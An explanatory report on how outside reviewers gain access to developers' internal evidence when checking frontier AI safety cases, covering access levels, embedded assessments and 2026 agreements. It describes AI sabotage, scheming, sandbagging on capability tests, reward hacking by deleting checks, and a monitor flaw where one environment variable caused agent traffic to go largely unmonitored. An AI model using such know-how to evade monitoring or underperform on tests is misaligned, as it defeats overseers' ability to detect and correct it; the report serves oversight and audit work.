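# Reviewer access to internal evidence behind frontier AI safety arguments

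## Safety cases, their reviewers and the usual limits on access

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they train a model further, use it inside the company or release it, they increasingly explain why they think the step is safe enough. Governments and customers increasingly want somebody else to check those reasons, but most of the evidence needed to do so is not public. This *internal evidence* consists of training records, unreleased versions of the model, test logs, incident files, decision papers and what employees know. A *reviewer*, meaning anyone outside the developer's management line who checks the safety argument, usually sees only a small part of this evidence.

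### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The standard definition quoted there requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given operating environment. The application and environment matter for AI because a model that is safe enough as a chat assistant behind filters may not be safe enough as an agent with unrestricted access to a company's servers.

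An invented example shows the parts. Suppose a developer wants a new model to write and run code on its own research computers.

- Top claim: the model can do this work without an unacceptable risk of serious sabotage.
  - Supporting claim: the model cannot carry out serious sabotage without setting off the company's automatic monitor. The evidence is a set of tests in which staff instructed the model to hide harmful changes in code, with the transcript of each run (the full record of reasoning, actions and results) and notes on elicitation, the prompting, tools, training and computing power that the testers used to get the model's best performance.
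  - Supporting claim: the monitor covers every session, and staff act on its alarms. The evidence is a count of sessions run against sessions monitored, and a log of alarms with what somebody did about each one.

A reviewer who can only prompt the model could repeat some of the tests under the first supporting claim. Prompting cannot settle the second supporting claim, because it concerns the company. The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the tested model is the same as the one now in use. The company's records are the natural place to check this.

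Safety cases are easier to make in older industries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on stable designs, clear system boundaries and known ways of failing. An AI model's behaviour varies with the prompt, and its risks change when a developer trains it a little more or connects it to new software. A safety case for a model can therefore go out of date quickly, and a reviewer has to ask which version and setting each piece of evidence came from.

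### How training produces records

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two main stages.

In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment in enormous quantities of text and other data. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments more probable. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. This stage produces lists of data sources and the filters applied to them, the training code and its settings, and running logs of prediction error and computing power used. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, partly so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work.

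Reinforcement learning follows, usually after some training on example conversations. The model works in training environments, each a task with an automatic grader. A typical environment might contain a broken program and a set of checks that the repaired program must pass. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever the high-scoring attempts had in common more likely. This causes many problems, because if deleting the checks earns full marks, training makes the model more likely to delete them. This stage leaves behind the environments, the grader's code, the scores, more checkpoints and many transcripts. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and where the developer keeps this chain of thought, the training transcripts can show how the model arrived at a high score.

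Testing and use also produce records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of material that a company could give an auditor access to, including checkpoint histories, training run records, scoring rubrics, board minutes, approval emails and casual conversations with employees. A reviewer with a series of checkpoints can see when in training a capability or an unwanted behavior appeared.

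### Levels of access to a model

The usual terms for access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted them to AI and added a category for material around the model. The table below follows their scheme, with one addition from Brundage and colleagues, who count the chain of thought as grey-box access.

| Level | What the reviewer gets | What it makes possible |
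|---|---|---|
| Query access ("black-box") | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | Standard test sets; attacks written by hand or found by automated trial and error |
| Probabilities or reasoning ("grey-box") | The probability of each possible next fragment, or the chain of thought | Attacks guided by the probabilities; reading the reasoning that precedes an answer |
| Weights and internal activity ("white-box") | The weights, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks; study of internal mechanisms; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
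| Material around the model ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results, staff | Checks on data and methods; better-aimed tests |

The first three levels build on one another. Material around the model is separate, because a reviewer with a complete copy of the weights could still not know what data the model was trained on or whether anyone reads the monitor's alarms. White-box access does not require giving the reviewer a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which the reviewer runs any analysis through an interface while the weights stay where they are.

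Papers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, under white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box access" in a published review unless the review also lists what the reviewer had access to.

Casper and colleagues made the early and still standard argument that query access is not enough. There are so many possible inputs that testers must guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. Query access also hides the separate parts of a system, so a tester who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. And a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A reviewer with the weights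 can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching blindly, and can use fine-tuning to look for harmful abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. A reviewer with the documents and data can trace a problem to the decision that caused it. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should state what access they had, and that audits that need more scrutiny need more access.

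*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, defends query access as the minimum for any informative audit. Querying produces concrete evidence about the specific system under review, works whatever the system's inner design, and carries fewer of the risks that come with deeper access. These are real advantages, and documents alone would not provide the first. But the paper goes too far in treating the results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the model behaves the same way in a test as outside one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, among the main limits of testing a finished model. Apollo, an organisation that specialises in testing models for deception, adds that some of the worst risks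 may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The two 2024 papers are compatible on the main point, which is that query access is necessary but not enough for many of the claims in a safety case.

### Who the reviewers are

What a reviewer can insist on depends largely on who pays for the review and whether the developer can refuse it.

Contracted evaluators have done most of the review work so far. They test a model under an agreement with its developer, and according to Brundage and colleagues, their funding generally comes from a mixture of philanthropy and company payments. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The developer can decline to sign an agreement, narrow its scope or not invite the evaluator back. Brundage and colleagues argue that this puts implicit pressure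 on evaluators to avoid findings that might lose them access to the next model. Philanthropic money does not remove that pressure, since a well-funded evaluator still needs the developer to grant access.

Government testing bodies can be in a similar position. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which, according to Brundage and colleagues, receives £66 million a year and has over 100 technical staff, but developers have taken part in its testing voluntarily.

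An embedded assessor works inside the developer, typically in its offices, with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares that access with what the developer gives employees who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to such assessments in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November. These commitments are voluntary, and the developer can also be the one paying the assessor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture directly while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming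 tool, Claude Code. That relationship is hard to reconcile with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer and to take no payment that depends on their findings.

A statutory auditor is one the law requires the developer to hire. Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year for an independent audit of compliance with the law. Companies hire their financial auditors in the same way, and that arrangement can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues note that before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit.

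Government inspectors are paid from public funds and can have compulsory power, which is the legal power to demand documents, answers, entry or testing, with a penalty for refusal. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power, banking and meat production as industries where onsite examination is common.

### What reviewers had received by early 2026

Brundage and colleagues, who describe practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer and that only a few received earlier or deeper access. Early access seldom began more than a few weeks before launch. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, a longer record than most developers have, but evaluators who reach a checkpoint through an interface can still only query it.

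Brundage and colleagues also give an inventory of the deepest engagements they knew of, those of the British and American government institutes, METR and Apollo Research. Besides testing through an interface, it consists of

- limited non-public documentation
- access to the chain of thought
- one staff interview
- "helpful-only" versions of models, which have minimal safety mitigations and so rarely refuse a request
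- private statements in which a company attested to specific facts.

This inventory combines access from several projects, and any single reviewer may not have had all of it. Reviewers usually saw the model's chain of thought in a fixed set of examples, not for each of their own queries. They rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained the model. The inventory may be slightly too short. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR describes receiving existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and more than one interview with key employees. Brundage and colleagues rank that review among the first to reach the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose for audits.

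Query access had its own defects. Brundage and colleagues report that some companies set very low query limits, updated a model in the middle of an evaluation, or substituted a weaker model at busy times without telling anyone. Evaluators had few ways to detect such a change, so they could not always be sure which model they had tested.

Access widened soon afterwards, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four companies joined this pilot exercise voluntarily. In September, Charnock and colleagues still described the typical outside evaluation as a test of checkpoints through an interface. Developers continued to decide, for the most part, how much a reviewer saw, under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public could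 rarely read.

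## Working out which evidence a safety argument requires

Starting from the safety case works better than asking the developer for everything relevant, which lets the developer decide what is relevant. The reviewer takes one claim at a time, works out what would make it false, and considers whether querying the model could reveal that. If it could not, the reviewer names the record, person or model version that could. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing whole reviews around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims.

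For example, a reviewer cannot use queries to test the claim that staff act on a monitor's alarms. The claim is false if staff leave alarms unopened, which the alarm log or the people on duty can reveal. So the reviewer asks for three months of the log, showing when somebody opened each alarm and what they did about it, and for half an hour with two of the people on duty. A request this specific is hard to answer with a slide presentation. If no such log exists, the reviewer learns that the claim rests on somebody's impression.

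In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. The reviewer should list the defeaters before the records arrive, because a reviewer who has already seen, for example, that forty alarms went unopened can easily decide that forty is too few to matter.

How much query access helps a reviewer depends on the kind of claim being tested. A single transcript of sabotage disproves the claim that a model never sabotages its tasks, however the reviewer obtained it. A thousand clean transcripts are much weaker evidence for the claim, because the model may have recognised the tests or may sabotage fewer than one in a thousand tasks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and hazardous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed as things that query access cannot reliably detect. Safety cases consist largely of claims that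 something will not happen, so these limits affect most safety cases.

### A worked example: very low risk of sabotage

Suppose a developer argues that a new model, working as an agent on the company's own computers, poses a very low risk of sabotage. The argument consists of four claims.

| Claim | Finding that would defeat it | What queries can show | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model cannot carry out serious sabotage unnoticed | The model succeeds with better tools, more attempts or further training; or the tested model differs from the one in use | A success, if the reviewer finds one. A failure means little if the model held back | Transcripts and elicitation settings for every sabotage test; a helpful-only version and the ability to fine-tune it; version records for the tested model and the one in use |
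| Honest reasoning: the chain of thought reveals why the model acts | Harmful actions with no trace in the reasoning before them; or training that rewarded reasoning for looking acceptable | Some mismatches, if the reviewer sees the raw reasoning | Raw chains of thought from training and internal use; the graders' code; a talk with the engineers who know whether any grader scored the reasoning |
| No harmful goals: the model has no tendency to work against its developer | Training environments that rewarded sabotage; or an early checkpoint that attempted it, followed by training that removed only the visible signs | Little, if the model recognises tests | A series of checkpoints; environments, scores and training transcripts; records of how staff responded to warning signs |
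| Effective monitoring: the company would catch an attempt in time | Sessions that the monitor does not cover, alarms that nobody reviewed, or an attack that the monitor misses | Nothing about coverage or staff | A list of every system on which the model can act, to compare with the monitored sessions; the alarm log; permission to attack the monitor |

The evidence in the row on harmful goals resembles what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, which studies the later stages of training leading up to a release. Apollo proposes these assessments as a better way to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

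These four claims are less independent than they look. A monitor that reads the chain of thought works only to the extent that the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. The capability tests are valid only if the model was trying, and a model with harmful goals might have a reason not to. A developer can present the claims as four layers of protection even though a model that conceals its intentions would weaken all of them. For each defeater, the reviewer should therefore also ask which other claims it would undermine. The reviewer also needs to know which claim the argument depends on most. If the model is plainly too weak for sabotage, the other claims serve as a backup, but once a developer concedes that the model is capable of it, the case depends entirely on them.

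Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) divides a narrower question, whether a model ever tries to subvert its own or its successors' alignment and control, into four claims. Apollo wants developers to be able to state confidently that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests suggest no propensity for it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that subversive reasoning would be detected. The claim about internal use has no counterpart in the table. It concerns what has already happened, so checking it requires logs, and a single incident would disprove it. The number of logs a reviewer must read depends on how rare the behaviour might be. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement that is now putting this division into practice, under which six Apollo staff will spend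 four months inside OpenAI, examining one area for each claim.

### Infrastructure, personnel and documents

Charnock and colleagues sort the ways of gathering internal evidence into three channels:

- infrastructure, such as monitoring systems, training environments, internal models and the sandboxes (sealed-off test computers) in which agents run
- personnel, through interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels
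- documentation, such as assessment results, agent logs and incident reports.

A reviewer needs to check documents, employees' accounts and live systems against one another because each is unreliable in its own way. A document describes the system as its author understood it at the time, and authors often write to persuade. Employees know things the documents leave out, but they forget things and may not want to embarrass colleagues. Inspecting a live system shows how it works now, but not why it was set up that way or how it worked earlier.

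Suppose a company's policy requires the monitor to cover every agent session. An engineer mentions that one research team runs its agents on a separate set of machines, and the reviewer searches the session database and finds 9,000 unmonitored sessions on those machines. The engineer's remark showed the reviewer where to look, the database supplied the number, and the policy established that the gap was a breach rather than a decision. Without all three, the finding would have been weaker or missed. Reviewers should also be somewhat wary when different kinds of evidence agree. If the engineer and the report's author both took a figure from the same dashboard, the reviewer has only one source for it.

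Some practical evidence supports hands-on access to infrastructure. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several vulnerabilities. Documents and interviews could not have revealed them, because nobody knew about them. The setting matters when reviewers talk to staff. AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid, direct, one-on-one communication with relevant staff, which is sensible because an engineer is unlikely to mention the separate machines if a company lawyer is in the room.

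Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant any further request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share any such reason with the evaluator. How often developers do this will depend on their contracts. If a reviewer has tied each request to a claim, a refusal with a reason is still useful, because the reviewer can then say in the published review which claim nobody outside the company has checked.

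### AI Assurance Levels

Two reviewers could approve the same sabotage case, one after reading a summary and the other after spending a month with the raw logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit supports. The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Access should increase with the scope of the audit and the level sought, and may extend to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

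At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. They set it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. At AAL-3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and examines more of the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet.

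In the sabotage case, for example, an auditor checking the monitoring claim at AAL-1 might accept the company's count of monitored sessions and list it as an assumption. At AAL-2 the auditor might recount the sessions from the logs. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had removed sessions from the logs beforehand, which requires a way to prove that the records are complete and unaltered.

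A single level for a whole audit can hide differences in how thoroughly each claim was checked, since the same team may recount the sessions but take the company's word on training. A reader should therefore look for what the auditor assumed about each claim. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. In the sabotage case, the conclusion about monitoring would lapse if the developer connected the model to systems that the monitor does not cover.

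### Whether deeper access changes the findings

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared shortly after leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. The title's claim is easy to defend in principle, since access is permission to look at something, while evidence is an observation that makes a particular claim more or less likely to be true. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats AI safety evaluations as scientific experiments and asks what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, ask much the same of AI benchmarks, and find that people often use GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. OpenAI also wants evaluation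 reports to state which claim a test was designed to examine and the evidence that the result is valid.

Experiments suggest that access sometimes decides what an audit finds. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective that the researchers had planted in a language model. Teams with the model's weights and training data found it, and the team with only query access did not, as Goyal, Cen and Ho recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The game is good evidence that auditors with only query access can miss a hidden goal. It is weaker evidence about what they should request instead, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the result alone doesn't show which mattered. Only one team was limited to query access, so skill and luck may also have played a part.

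Goyal and colleagues ran a more systematic study. They simulated audits by training a probe, a small neural network that receives some information about another model and makes the auditor's judgement. They then varied three resources:

- access, starting from the model's output alone, then adding its raw scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation) one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output
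- data, the number of queries or transcripts
- computing power, measured by the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks, and the most useful resource changed from task to task.

The fairness task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions for two groups differed, using 1,650 small models. Extra access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and extra queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 among the larger probes. With 100 queries and a large probe, the output alone gave an accurate estimate. This is expected because queries can measure a difference in outputs directly.

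In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input, and the probe had to detect the switch. Goyal and colleagues measured how reliably the probe separated honest answers from switched ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5, and neither more queries nor a larger probe made up for the missing access. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. It is harder for a developer to fake the whole calculation behind an answer than to swap the answer itself.

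The third task, detecting lies, used transcripts from four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters and was scored on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could replace most of that access, but it took many more transcripts. Without hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. One layer and 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. Only for Mistral's model could more transcripts fully make up for the missing layers.

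A reviewer could use these figures in a negotiation. If a developer will not expose the whole network, one layer may do nearly as well for lie detection, and thirty times as many transcripts may come close. But the same study also has the best support for the Brookings title. Goyal and colleagues trained the lie-detecting probes on models that had been instructed to lie. When they tested the probes on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the Llama probe scored 0.49. More data often made the results on new lies slightly worse, possibly because the probes were overfitted to the lies in their training data. An auditor with complete access to the model's internals could therefore report a score of 0.99 that had little to do with the lies that matter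 for sabotage. Reviewers should ask a developer with a lie detector for its results on kinds of lie that the detector was not trained on.

The study has limits as a guide to planning a review. Two of the tasks used very small models, and "computing power" meant the size of the auditor's probe. The study found that this size rarely mattered for detecting manipulation or lies, but that does not show how much computing power a reviewer needs to elicit dangerous capabilities. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to documents, logs or staff, though they suggest their method could extend to documents and logs.

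### Reviewing Google DeepMind's case from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reviewers can do with almost no help from the developer. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports involved far more contact with the developer.

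DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its surroundings. Tests on stand-in tasks indicated that the model lacked at least one of these.

The reviewers disputed the premise about stealth, which rests on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for this claim, but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short paragraph of analogy with human employees. They offered two counter-examples in which people caused severe harm without needing exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated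 $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion threshold that Barrett and colleagues chose for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that deliberate sabotage is harder to get past colleagues than an honest mistake, but a saboteur can make a change that looks like an honest mistake. The premise therefore needs evidence that the published case does not contain. Deeper access to the model would not have provided it, because checkpoints and hidden layers cannot show how much stealth a saboteur needs at Google.

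The reviewers got less far where the argument depended on facts about the company. They had to supply their own definition of severe harm because the case contains none. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They had no hazard analysis, no estimate of how serious a failure would be, and no account of what would make the case expire. Reviewers can request each of these missing items, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that they routinely obtain most of them. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research, which they could probably have learned in a few minutes from the record of that decision.

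## Agreeing the terms of access, confidentiality and publication

A reviewer who knows what evidence to ask for still has to agree terms with the developer, and developers have mostly written them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could publish only what OpenAI had reviewed and approved in writing. Anything they produced or discovered with an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. The contract terms were confidential too, so a tester who found them too strict could not describe them in public without permission.

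The agreements OpenAI signed in late 2026 are better in some ways, but they fall well short of what its chief executive promised two months earlier.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. Charnock and colleagues report that he also said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

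The two sides then began to specify terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, including private conversations with staff and no pay that depends on findings.

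On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each.

- Apollo Research will assess the four claims about subversion set out in the previous section. It plans one public report on the claim about training and another on the other three.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. A second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement.
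- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

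Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. Their answers define "employee-like access" specifically enough to be a useful standard for judging the agreements. Most details on OpenAI's side come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the fullest account of the four.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What OpenAI agreed to |
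|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least agent monitoring, agent security controls and model alignment | Mainly alignment and monitoring |
| How do they gather information? | Access equal to that of comparable staff; the developer grants further requests unless it has a specific reason not to | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests |
| How long does it last? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
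| When does it happen? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | One agreed period, with a fuller Transluce assessment intended for early 2027 |
| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | Terms agreed in advance; OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff |
| What becomes public? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact | Public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
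| Where do unresolved concerns go? | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, then government if those fail | For Transluce, a contact at OpenAI, then executives and a board committee |

Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right. A pilot can reasonably be smaller than the finished programme, but OpenAI has not published a date by which assessors will get what Altman promised.

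According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may sign contracts a month before those standards are settled. Hiring an auditor does not by itself determine how much the auditor will see, so the clauses below will matter for these contracts too.

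### Scope and the right to ask for more

Developers prefer a fixed list of what the reviewer may see, because each addition takes up staff time and people working inside a company learn things by accident, from an overheard conversation or an open screen. Reviewers want room to follow leads, and METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring system in March shows why. METR found that changing one environment variable, a software setting, caused the system to misclassify traffic from internal agents, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so no reviewer could have put it on a list in advance.

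A reasonable compromise is to fix the claims under review and let the list of evidence grow. Transluce can request more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so the public will at least learn of refusals. The clause should also set a deadline for answers, because in a six-week review an answer in week five comes too late to be of much use.

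The length of a review raises the same problem. Developers and evaluators can plan around a fixed period, but the work often takes longer. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident took six days on site instead of the planned two. Findings about monitoring also go out of date as the company changes its systems. Where continuous review is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of flexible length, with a return visit after a serious incident or a major change.

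Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how much depends on wording. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess Apollo's claims. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

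Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access, so their statements do not quite contradict each other. OpenAI's announcement offered "selected" models and checkpoints for a first stage, which gave it some room to limit access. But it also offered monitoring systems and flagged behaviours for that stage, and it is hard to see how one part of one model's training could include those. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI has narrowed what it announced. Talks were continuing on 5 December, and outsiders cannot tell whether the offer has narrowed without seeing the agreement.

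A narrow scope can be acceptable. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and readers know that its findings will be about that run. Apollo's four claims are much broader, and evidence from one part of one run could not support them all. The scope clause should therefore list the models, systems and dates that the reviewer can examine for each claim.

### Access like a named employee's

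"Employee-like access" is vague unless the agreement specifies which kind of employee, because companies also restrict their own staff, commonly to what their tasks require. A developer could therefore give a reviewer very little access and still truthfully say that some employees have no more. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the reviewer's access to that of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. An agreement could name one such job, list every exception and give a reason for each. The reviewer and someone in that job could then run the same search of the company's files and compare the results.

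OpenAI's assessors would probably fail that comparison. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that none of them had access to the company's internal Slack, and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

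Developers have some reason for caution, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or may give away an unrelated secret. But a rule like this deters the employees a reviewer most needs to hear from, those with something to say that their managers would not like. Fear of dismissal may deter them further. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies shortly after the company fired all three from its safety and alignment staff. They believed that communications about the firing had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal, such as drawing on independent safety organisations. This is one side's account of a dispute with the company, but Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and knew how such work had operated.

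Restricting what reviewers publish would be better than restricting whom they talk to. Apollo's agreement already restricts publication, since Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. With that protection in place, OpenAI could approve whole teams in advance and promise not to punish anyone who speaks to an assessor in good faith.

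### Devices, premises and notes

Developers generally want reviewers to work on the premises, using company computers, which can help both sides. The developer avoids sending credentials over the internet, where a weakness in the reviewer's security could expose the model. The reviewer may be shown material in a supervised office that the developer would never send out. Charnock and colleagues regard deeper access to sensitive information as the main benefit of embedded assessments.

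The disadvantage for reviewers is that a developer can log everything they open on its computers. Security staff need these logs to spot leaks, but the team under review could use them to see which leads the reviewers are following. The agreement can let security staff keep the logs but forbid them to share the logs with that team. Reviewers should also be able to bring their own software, because a developer's search tool may not cover the records that matter. Transluce, for example, can use some of its own tools and evaluations on the models available to it.

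Notes are harder to agree on because they carry information out of the building. In American patent cases, experts examine the other side's source code on secured computers, take no copies away and have every inspection logged. Charnock and colleagues suggest having lawyers review a reviewer's notes or having a neutral third party hold them in escrow. Escrow is better for the reviewer because a company lawyer who reads interview notes will find out who said what. Notes in escrow stay private and can still support a finding that the developer later disputes.

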